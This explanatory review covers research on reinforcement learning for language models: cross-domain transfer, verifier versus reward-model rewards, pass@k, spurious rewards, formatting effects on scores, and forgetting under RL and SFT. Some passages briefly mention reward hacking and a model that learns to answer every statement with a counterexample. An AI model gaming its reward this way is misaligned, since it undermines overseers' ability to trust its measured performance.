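Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report in *REASONING GYM* that training on puzzles transfers to other tasks more than the six-field study might suggest. They built over 100 programs that generate reasoning problems and check the answers, then ran RL on one category of problem at a time with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters.

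Training on algorithmic problems, such as sorting and searching, raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised scores in algebra by 21.8 points and in a category called cognition by 13.1, even though the model made little progress at the games. Logic training added 13.3 points in cognition and 9.1 in problems about graphs. But training on either algebra or games lowered scores on ARC puzzles by a little over 2 points, and logic training lowered scores on games by 0.8.

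Gains within a category were often smaller than gains across categories. When Stojanovski and colleagues held back one task from a category and trained on the others, the held-back task improved by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithmic problems and 2.0 in cognition. The games score rose from zero to 3.3%, which the paper presents as a new ability, but that is only about five correct answers across three runs of 50 problems. These tests used different problems from the cross-category ones, so the results don't show that training on algorithms improves algebra more than training on algebra does. They do suggest that these human-defined categories are a weaker guide to which skills transfer than their names imply.

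It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from better reasoning. Part of the early rise in reward came from the model learning the required answer format. The published accuracy figures exclude the format bonus, but a model that states its answers clearly will presumably have more of them counted as correct. After training on algorithms, geometry accuracy jumped from under 1%, and a fair amount of that gain could come from clearer answers.

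On tests from outside the puzzle collection, which are a better guide to transfer, the gains depended on the model. After RL on the generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, Qwen's score on MATH rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model of the same size, rose from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K both gained half a point, well within the margin of error. Qwen models respond unusually readily to mathematical RL, and most experiments in this area use them, so the amount of transfer may be different in other model families.

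### When the answer format is part of the result

Counterexamples make a good test of narrow training because the narrowness is easy to describe. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) took true theorems from undergraduate mathematics and removed one condition from each to make false statements. They kept 4,707 false statements, each with a short program that could check whether a proposed counterexample worked. They trained Qwen3-4B on examples with SFT and then with RL, using only false statements throughout.

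On 201 new false statements, the base model found a valid counterexample 30% of the time. SFT raised this to 35%, too small a change to be statistically clear, and RL raised it to 50%. Six commercial models scored 42% to 58% on the same problems. Zouak and colleagues also tested their own models on 347 true theorems, phrased like the training problems, and counted how often each model recognised them as true. The base model recognised 27%, but after SFT the figure fell to zero because the model had learned to produce a counterexample to anything. RL raised it to 65%, even though the training still contained no true statements.

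This recovery depended on the reward. The 65% came from a reward with no partial credit. A second reward also gave points for each condition that a counterexample met, and deducted points when the model said that no counterexample existed. The model trained with it did equally well on false statements but reached only 34% on true ones, a gap that testing only for counterexamples would have missed. Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit.

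The true theorems are an imperfect test because a model that called every statement true would get full marks. With the training-style prompt, the model did not do this, since the same model also found counterexamples to half of the false statements. When Zouak and colleagues instead asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, the score rose from 36% for the base model to 84% after RL. A general tendency to answer "true" could explain some of this rise.

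Zouak and colleagues counted a response only if the model committed to an answer, and they warn that a more lenient rule makes untrained models look substantially better. This caution applies well beyond counterexamples. In their main result, the checking program could read only 42% of the base model's counterexamples, compared with about 95% after RL. Among the readable ones, the base model was right about 71% of the time and the RL model about 53%. A good part of the overall rise in correct counterexamples, from 30% to 50%, could therefore come from better formatting. The lower accuracy among readable answers doesn't mean that RL made the model worse at mathematics, because the base model may have written readable answers mainly to the easier problems.

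Zouak and colleagues report that the model also transfers to GSM8K, MATH-500 and a college mathematics exam. They used the same prompts for every model and did not train on those tests' answer formats. This makes it less likely that the results come from familiarity with the format, though the transfer is still from one kind of mathematics to another.

### Professions that pretraining covers thinly

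Only two tests in these experiments come close to professional work, and neither shows much transfer. None of the tests covers law. RL on mathematics raised scores by 2.6 points on HeadQA, a set of health-care exams, compared with 15.1 points on graduate science. Medical exams probably depend more on recalling facts than on long chains of reasoning, and training on mathematics does not teach medical facts. On FinQA, a finance test, training in six fields gave no clear advantage over training in mathematics alone.

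If pretraining exposure does matter, it may vary within a profession. Statutes, court judgments and medical papers are public and plentiful, so a general model's training data probably includes a lot of law and medicine. It includes far less about how a particular insurer assesses a claim or how a firm marks up a contract. RL on mathematics might help a model reason about a published judgment, but it is unlikely to teach the insurer's procedure. For such company-specific work, the six-field study suggests training on the work itself, and the FinQA result suggests using varied examples and testing on documents from a different source.

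This supports specialised training data more strongly than it supports a separate specialist model. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues combined all six fields in one run, the thinly covered fields improved about as much as when each was trained on separately. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters and every task had a checkable answer, so the result may not hold for a much bigger mixture or for work that needs judgement. If it does hold, a company with private claims files has an advantage only while developers of general models can't obtain similar files.

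## Checkable answers against human preferences: an experiment that separates reward from task

All the RL runs in the single-field experiments used checkable answers, so they can't show whether a preference reward would have done as well. Yin and colleagues, at the University of California, Riverside, compared the two kinds of reward on small models. Mathematics and programming scores rose by similar amounts with either reward, but conversation improved far more when a reward model scored answers to open-ended requests. The similar gains in mathematics and programming are surprising. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) gives the usual view that reward models have done little for hard reasoning problems and are open to reward hacking.

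### One recipe, three sets of prompts

Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and used about 5,000 prompts. The Math prompts were competition problems. The Web prompts were academic questions with a single reference answer, such as how much work is done by friction on a dragged weight. The Chat prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for help with a school science project or for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the Chat prompts, about 220, involved mathematics or statistics.

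The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model (RM). Only the reward model could score the Chat prompts, because they have no reference answers. That leaves five combinations of prompts and reward.

Yin and colleagues kept the rest of the training setup the same. They used PPO, the older RL method with a second network. The model wrote one answer per prompt and went through its prompts 15 times, which took about three hours on eight processors. The two Math runs used the same problems in the same order, so any systematic difference between them must come from the reward.

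Yin and colleagues tested the models themselves, with these results in per cent:

| Run | Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | none | 71.6 | 7.7 | 6.1* | 1.6* |
| Math-RLVR | mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Math-RM | mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web-RLVR | academic questions | verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
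| Web-RM | academic questions | reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat-RM | chat | reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The starred scores come from *GRLO*, the first version of the paper, which tested the models slightly differently. The AIME column shows the average score across the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. For AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, corrected for length.

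### Why the reward mattered for conversation and hardly at all for mathematics

The five trained models scored within 2.2 points of each other on MATH500. Yin and colleagues trained another configuration twice with different random seeds, and its two scores differed by 2.0 points, so the spread among the five is about what chance would produce. Math-RLVR has a small lead on AIME. The verifier also seems slightly better for programming. On MBPP, a second set of short programming exercises, the two verifier runs scored 61.1% and 62.2%, while the three reward-model runs scored between 56.1% and 57.6%.

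A reward model can help with mathematics partly because it gives more feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a trade-off between noisy preference scores and a verifier's cleaner scores, which may rarely be positive. If a model solves a problem once in 13 attempts, a verifier gives the other 12 the same score of zero. A reward model can still give a higher score to an attempt that set the problem up properly but made an error at the end.

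Conversational performance depended on the combination of reward and prompts. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points on the Math prompts and 12.7 on the Web prompts. Moving from Math to Web prompts added 5.2 points under the verifier and 13.5 under the reward model, and moving on to Chat prompts added another 13.4. A reward model presumably does little to improve conversation when every answer is a short derivation, because there are few differences between answers for it to score.

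But even Math-RLVR went from about 2% to 30% on AlpacaEval. Some of that gain is probably just from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder requests, 25.6% of the base model's responses hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% of Math-RLVR's.

Longer answers don't explain the rest. Chat-RM's AlpacaEval answers averaged 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the runs trained with a verifier, but the AlpacaEval score already corrects for length. On Arena-Hard, correcting for length and formatting lowered the scores of the runs that included Chat prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points and didn't change the ranking.

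Training on open-ended tasks may not require a reward model. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) turn these tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. The answer key still depends on human judgement about which option is better.

### Mixing prompts and training in stages

A developer who wants both skills could mix the prompts. Yin and colleagues trained one model on Math and Chat prompts together, all scored by the reward model, and it reached 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. A second model, trained on Web prompts scored by a verifier and Chat prompts scored by the reward model, reached 77.6% and 43.6%. Neither model beat Chat-RM on either test. After five passes through the data, the second model scored only 10.6% on AlpacaEval, when Chat-RM was already at 42.4%.

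The mixtures did well on Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. They won 76.6% and 72.9% of comparisons, while the base model won 26.5%. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group had trained with checkable answers on about 46 times as many questions, won 65.0%. So the extra checkable questions did not make up for the missing chat prompts, although General-Reasoner had the best AIME score, at 16.1%.

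Training in stages gave less consistent results. In *GRLO*, Yin and colleagues first trained on open-ended prompts with the reward model and then on mathematics with a verifier. The second stage raised the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 by 6.7 points each, or two more problems out of 30. Its MATH500 score fell slightly, from 79.2% to 78.4%, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 45.8% to 51.1%. In the same experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, however, the AlpacaEval score fell from 35.7% to 29.8%. A late stage of checkable training may therefore be worth adding for hard mathematics, but its side effects are difficult to predict.

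### A larger model, another family and a second judge

*GRLO* also covers Qwen3-8B. RL on mathematics with a verifier brought it to 80.4% on MATH500 and 23.6% on AlpacaEval. RL on open-ended prompts with the reward model brought it to 81.4% and 57.8%. The pattern is the same as in the smaller model, except in programming, where the open-ended run scored 85.4% on HumanEval and the mathematics run scored 56.1%. The two runs differed in both prompts and reward, so the comparison can't establish which one caused the gap.

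The later version of the paper repeats four of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Mathematics performance changed little with either reward, with MATH500 scores going from 43.6% to between 42.6% and 47.8%. On Arena-Hard, the starting model won 26.0%, the two verifier runs 25.0% and 27.2%, Math-RM 31.4% and Chat-RM 45.9%. This makes the conversational result more convincing, because the starting model could already hold a conversation, so the gain can't be explained by the model simply learning to answer.

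All the conversational scores depend on judges that are language models. The main judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from the same developer as the Qwen models being trained, and Yin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as a second one. A judge from another company guards against biases specific to one model family, but is less help against biases that most models share, such as favouring tidy and confident answers. If the reward model has those biases too, then Chat-RM was trained towards preferences very similar to the ones used to score it.

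### Does RL add skill or draw it out?

If rewards as different as these produce nearly the same mathematics score, the model may already have been able to do the mathematics. The programming results suggest the same. In *GRLO*, RL on 1,000 open-ended prompts, mostly requests for analysis and explanation, raised MBPP from 0.25% to 62.9%. A model could not learn to program from those prompts, so the base model must have had the skill and failed to show it. Yin and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B-Base's MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training, just by replacing written-out codes for line breaks with real line breaks.

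Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make the general case that RLVR mostly draws out existing skill. Like the six-field study, they use pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one correct answer in *k* attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its average success rate is 5% with one attempt per problem and about 96% with 64. After RL, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average rises to 45% with one attempt but is only 50% with 64. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can solve fewer problems.

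Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. In one of their own training runs, accuracy at one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems while pass@256 fell. A model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so they read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

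Yue and colleagues also argue that the RL model's solutions were already likely under the base model. The evidence for this is weaker, because it comes from two AIME problems with 16 answers each. Distillation, in which a model imitates the solutions of a stronger one, did better in their tests, raising the whole pass@k curve. For a company building a specialist, this would mean that a better teacher can expand the range of problems the model can solve when more RL of the usual kind can't. They leave open whether much larger RL runs could do the same. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can if it follows a curriculum.

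The results of Yin and colleagues only partly fit. Over the three AIME exams together, these were the pass@k scores:

| Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.7 | 22.3 | 33.3 |
| Math-RLVR | 14.3 | 28.4 | 38.9 |
| Math-RM | 12.5 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| Web-RLVR | 12.1 | 29.4 | 42.2 |
| Chat-RM | 11.7 | 26.9 | 36.7 |

Overall, the base model did not catch up with the trained models within 32 attempts, but Yue and colleagues saw the clearest reversals at 128 or more. It did catch up on the 2026 exam, where at 32 attempts it solved 36.7% of the problems, the same as Web-RLVR and more than Math-RLVR (30.0%) or Chat-RM (26.7%). That exam is the most interesting of the three because it is the newest and the least likely to have been in the model's pretraining data. But it has only 30 problems, and the base model solved just two more than Math-RLVR.

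The dispute matters most where someone can check the answers. A programmer with a good test suite can sample 100 programs and keep one that passes, so the programmer may lose something when RL narrows the range of programs the model writes. A client who asks for a letter sees only one, so training is mainly useful for making a good letter likely, whether or not the base model could have written it on the 200th try.

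### Random rewards on Qwen models

Experiments with random rewards, like those Cheng, Hao and colleagues cited, suggest that some models need hardly any information from the reward to improve. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with true rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models.

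Random scores should cancel out, because they push each kind of answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping, which caps how far a token's probability can move, prevents this. If the cap is 20% and a token already has a probability of 90%, the upper limit is 108%, which is impossible to reach, so the cap only stops downward pushes, at 72%. Over many random pushes, the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to do. Here, it tended to reason by writing code without running it, which works well for this model. The share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

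*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers another explanation, that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that none of its own training data appears among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That is a fair point about its own experiments, but it assumes the list is complete, and the problem with MATH-500 is in the test rather than the RL data.

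*Checking the Checkers* describes another view, which holds that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models are simply harmed less by random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests part of this idea with two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one after a further 5 billion tokens. Both trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, so the quality of the answers can't explain why the outcomes differed. Something in those 5 billion tokens, little more than 0.1% of the model's training data up to that point, changed how it responded to the training.

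Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that putting questions in the official chat format sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models, so training can look impressive by reversing that drop. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several RL papers with official ones, taking *Spurious Rewards* as their first case.

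This weakens the claim that a reward model is as good as a verifier for mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Base comes from the same developer, and if almost any reward brings out its existing mathematical ability, a tie between two rewards is weak evidence about the quality of either. The Llama runs don't resolve this, because both rewards produced small gains there. A harder test would need a field in which the base model is weak and random rewards don't improve its performance.

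### How much of the gain is answer format

Format could produce a similar illusion. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) took four base models with about 7 billion parameters and their RL versions, and scored their stored answers to multiple-choice tests outside mathematics twice. With marking programs copied from public code, the average gain from RL was 22.5 points. With a program that accepted an answer wherever the model stated it, the gain was 4.0 points. Pooled over the comparisons, 82% of the gain measured with the copied programs came from RL models putting their answers in the box that those programs check first. When language models read the responses independently, the estimated share was 77%.

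This is a serious problem for claims that training on mathematics transfers to other fields, but the size of the effect varies a lot. The share fell to 56% when the marking program also looked for answers in the text. It was about 2% for the one larger pair that Lyu could analyse, with 32 billion parameters. Lyu also used his own prompts, so the 82% doesn't apply directly to published scores.

The mathematics gains that Yin and colleagues report appear to come mostly from fewer reasoning errors. They had a model sort the wrong answers on MATH500 into format errors and reasoning errors, and inspected the format errors of the main runs by hand. Format errors fell from 1.8% of problems in the base model to 0.6% in Math-RLVR, and reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 19.6%. Chat-RM ended with almost the same figures, at 0.8% and 20.0%. Yin and colleagues attribute the early differences in programming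 scores mostly to how fast each run learned the response format. After one pass through the data, Math-RLVR scored 7.3% on HumanEval and Math-RM scored 73.2%, but four passes later both scored about 80%.

### What a professional specialist could take from this

At this scale, training on mathematics produced little specialisation in mathematics. Math-RLVR beat Chat-RM by only 0.6 points on MATH500 and 2.6 on AIME, but scored 31 points lower on AlpacaEval, which measures conversational quality. With 5,000 prompts, both models were probably still learning what the base model could nearly do already. Months of RL on one field might make their abilities differ much more.

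The conversational result is closer to professional work, since a letter of advice has no answer key either. It suggests that a developer should train on requests like the ones clients send, with a scorer that can tell good responses from bad. None of these tests shows whether a reward model fitted to general preferences can do that in law or medicine. People comparing two chat answers can usually see which is clearer, but they may well miss that the clearer one cites a repealed statute. A reward model trained on their choices would then fail to penalise the error too. Rubric rewards, with criteria written by experts, are one attempt to fix this.

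The tasks were also much simpler than most professional work. The models had at most 3,072 tokens for each training answer, and they never searched a document store, ran a tool or revised a draft after a client's reply. In a long professional task, a verifier may be able to check some steps, such as whether a spreadsheet adds up, while the rest needs judgement. The closest comparison in this experiment is the run that combined a verifier for academic questions with a reward model for chat. It scored lower on AlpacaEval than the run that used the reward model on the academic questions alone.

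## What a model forgets when it is trained on one task

A language model usually loses less of its earlier skill when it is trained on a single task with RL than with SFT. Huan and colleagues saw this after training on mathematics, but their SFT runs also changed the parameters much more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on more equal terms. They proposed that many different ways of answering can get a perfect score on a new task, and that RL tends to find one close to what the model already did. Other groups have confirmed the difference but disagree about its cause, and most of the evidence comes from short runs on small models.

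### Comparing the best runs of each method

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires calling the right software function. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. The RL runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. In the SFT runs, the models imitated correct examples from other sources, such as mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and chemistry answers written by GPT-4o.

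Six tests unrelated to the new tasks measured how much the language models forgot. They covered common sense, general knowledge, common misconceptions, following exact instructions and basic programming. The robot's test was how well it could still open and close drawers, a skill it had before the new training.

How much each method forgets depends on its settings, so comparing one run of each would prove little. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models, using overlapping ranges of learning rates for the two methods. At each level of skill on the new task, they compared the runs from each method that had kept the most of their earlier skills.

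RL raised accuracy on the new task and left scores on older tasks nearly flat, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered the older scores. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a sharp drop on the older ones. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old skill at first but lost it quickly as accuracy on the new task got high. The trade-off for SFT on chemistry was the same at 7 and 14 billion parameters.

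Lower scores could just mean that a model had stopped giving answers in the expected format, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change from the base model, the RL model scored 0.94, and an SFT model that had learned the new task about as well scored 0.56. SFT had changed much more than the format of the model's answers, though this doesn't prove that the knowledge was gone.

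### A law of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that one number predicts the loss, whichever method produced it:

$$\text{drift}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|x))\big]$$

The prompts *x* come only from the new task, so a developer could track this divergence during training without any of the old data. Its direction matters, because the law uses KL(base‖new) while the usual penalty in RL is KL(new‖base). KL(base‖new) averages over the base model's answers and grows large when training makes the base's usual answers very unlikely.

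The strongest evidence comes from a toy experiment. A small image network that could already classify pictures of clothing learned to tell even digits from odd ones. It answered by naming any digit of the right kind, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct for a picture of a 4. The experiment measured forgetting as the loss of the network's ability to classify clothing. Over hundreds of runs, a single curve relating drift to forgetting fit both RL and SFT and explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

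For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates, but it could also have other causes. In the toy experiment, KL(new‖base) did almost as well as the direction used in the law, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the parameters had moved had an R² of at most 0.58.

Another group had found that RL changes relatively few parameters, which might have explained why it forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the small number of changed parameters to a low-precision number format that rounds small changes away. When they used a more precise format, the changes spread across the network and performance stayed the same.

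They also tested the law by building an "oracle" for SFT. For each digit image, they calculated the mix of correct labels closest to the network's existing guesses, then trained on labels drawn from that mix. This version of SFT kept more old skill than RL did. A network trained with SFT on an RL-trained network's outputs also matched RL's trade-off. The forgetting under SFT therefore came from the answers it imitated, at least in this small setting.

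### Why reweighting moves a model less

Suppose a base model gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.1, and wrong answers 0.5 in total. In RL the model produces the common correct answer four times as often as the rare one and so reinforces it four times as often. The two keep their ratio as the wrong answers disappear, and end at 0.8 and 0.2. The distance from the base is

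$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{base})=0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1}=\ln 2\approx 0.69$$

Now suppose SFT uses a teacher who always gives the rarer answer. The model ends with all its probability on that answer, and the distance is ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Both models are always right, but the second has moved more than three times as far.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under simplifying conditions, RL with rewards of 1 and 0 converges to the perfect solution with the smallest KL(new‖base). They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally meet those conditions.

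The theorem also uses KL(new‖base), while the law uses KL(base‖new). In the example, KL(base‖new) is infinite for both trained models, because each gives zero probability to wrong answers that the base gave half the time. Real models don't reach zero. If both leave 1% on wrong answers, and the SFT model leaves another 1% on the common correct answer, KL(base‖new) is about 1.6 for RL and 3.2 for SFT. RL is therefore closer to the base in both directions. The theorem explains why RL stays close, but it doesn't prove that staying close prevents forgetting.

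### Fresh answers or negative examples?

RL, unlike SFT, also learns from wrong answers. Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that RL forgets less than SFT, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that Lai's group attributes this to these negative examples. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same explanation as an effect of how RL calculates an answer's advantage. The two descriptions overlap because wrong answers are the ones with negative advantages.

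Both groups tested the idea and rejected it. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a method that samples answers from the current model and trains it only on the correct ones. The model forgot roughly as little as it did with ordinary RL. They also tried a method that trains the model on both right and wrong answers from other models, and it forgot roughly as much as it did with SFT.

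Chen and colleagues at Princeton trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training tasks were following exact instructions, answering MMLU questions, and solving Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters supplied the answers. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Both are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement. GRPO is the group-average method, and REINFORCE is an older RL method that skips the advantage calculation.

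| Model | Trained task | SFT: gain / loss | REINFORCE: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
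| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Models trained with REINFORCE mostly learned less than those trained with GRPO and forgot just as little. The exception was instruction following, where the Llama model gained about the same with either method but forgot twice as much with REINFORCE, so GRPO's advantage calculation may give some protection against forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following.

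Some of the SFT losses look too large to be explained by lost knowledge. Before training, the Llama model won 41.6% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, the conversation test. After SFT on Countdown it won none, probably because it had stopped writing ordinary replies. After RL on Countdown it won 42.0%.

Chen and colleagues then tested how recently the model must have generated the answers it trains on. In one version of SFT, the model wrote answers once, before training, and learned from the correct ones, but it still forgot badly. In another, it wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. This version matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting, and it takes less compute than RL, which needs new answers at every step. On-policy distillation, where a teacher model scores the student's own answers, also relies on newly generated answers.

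The KL explanation doesn't easily account for the failure of the first version. In the worked example, sampling from the base and keeping the correct answers gives a mix of 80% and 20%, which is the perfect solution closest to the base. By the reasoning behind the oracle test, this should be ideal training data. The likely problem is sample size. The digit network chose among ten labels, whereas a language model can phrase an answer in countless ways, and Chen and colleagues sampled only five answers per question. Repeated training on those five presumably pulls the model towards their exact wording. The model did end up far from its base, so training on data that starts close to the base doesn't guarantee that the model will stay close.

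### Where KL predicts forgetting poorly

Chen and colleagues checked the law in their own runs, measuring KL divergence on the new task in the same direction, KL(base‖new). Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting.

Some pairs of runs contradict the law. When the smallest Llama model trained on MMLU questions with its own early answers, its KL was 39.3 and it lost 34.6 points elsewhere. With the larger model's answers, its KL was higher, at 48.4, but it lost only 28.9 points. A small Qwen model lost 14.0 points at a KL of 3.0, while the small Llama model reached a KL of 70.6 after RL on Countdown and lost no points.

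Countdown produced much larger KL values than the other tasks, so pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation. In the figures Chen and colleagues publish for the two smallest models, RL always had the lowest KL and the smallest loss within each task. KL therefore seems useful for comparing runs of one model on one task, but a developer couldn't pick a single safe limit for every task.

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either RL or SFT. They looked for the attention heads that mattered to each model's answers. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. The base model relied on 297 of its 576 heads. The RL model relied on 68% of those 297, and the SFT model on 52%. The RL model also kept more of its old skills, even though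 its outputs differed more from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.

This apparent counterexample doesn't test the law directly, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks, whereas the law uses KL on the new one. According to their method section, they also started RL from the SFT model, so the KL for RL includes any drift from SFT. They don't publish the KL values or the old-skill scores behind the claim.

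The head counts are also hard to interpret. The SFT model used 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the base model's set, not far below the observed 52%. SFT may have reorganised the model almost completely, or the search may pick substantially different heads each time it runs. Repeating the search on the unchanged base model would help distinguish these explanations. The search also used science questions, which were the new task, so the results provide little evidence about where the old skills sit.

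### What released models lost

Averages can hide forgetting. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly before training and 80 afterwards may have lost ten answers and gained ten others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared individual answers before and after training. They covered almost 30 combinations of model and training, most of them released by other developers, on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. To allow for lucky guesses, they calculated

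$$F_{\text{true}}=\max\!\left(F-\frac{(1-a_{\text{before}})(1-a_{\text{after}})}{k-1},\;0\right)$$

where *F* is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, *a* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. With four options, the correction removes about 1.3 of the ten lost answers in the example. It is probably too small, because it spreads the later errors evenly over all questions, and a question the model had to guess before is one it may well have to guess again. If it guessed at all the same questions both times, luck alone would turn about five right answers into wrong ones.

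Training base models to reason at length greatly improved their mathematics and logic and mostly caused little forgetting, though losses were larger in general knowledge and especially in culture. Models specialised for law or medicine may be vulnerable to similar losses, since much of the work in those fields depends on remembering particular facts.

Harmon and colleagues pooled RL and SFT in this part of the study because the two behaved similarly. This similarity suggests that the choice between them can matter less in practice than it did in the controlled experiments. It doesn't refute those experiments, because the released models differ in their data, starting points and amount of training.

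Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist whose training included RL, lost correct answers in every category. Much of the loss came from the model ignoring the prompt, and it sometimes produced random text in several languages. It also had a limit of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for most of the other models. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that another group trained with RL, forgot and gained very little, so its training may have barely changed it.

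Training on narrow data looked risky for models that had already learned to follow instructions. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained on programming solutions, had consistently high forgetting and small gains elsewhere. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broader mix, had less forgetting and larger gains. Part of the coding models' loss was again due to format, because they sometimes gave a number when the answer should have been a letter. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results for heavily trained models.

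### Replaying old data

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training. Developers of open-weight models seldom publish their training data, so Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used public web text as a substitute. They took four Qwen models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters and used SFT to train each on 1,000 examples of a writing task, such as composing headlines or simplifying text. They tested old skills on the same six benchmarks as Shenfeld and colleagues. These are the averages over all models and five tasks, in points:

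| Training | Loss of old skill | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| SFT with a weak KL penalty | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| SFT with equal replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| SFT with equal replay and a weak penalty | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| SFT with equal replay and a stronger penalty | −0.1 | 1.5 |

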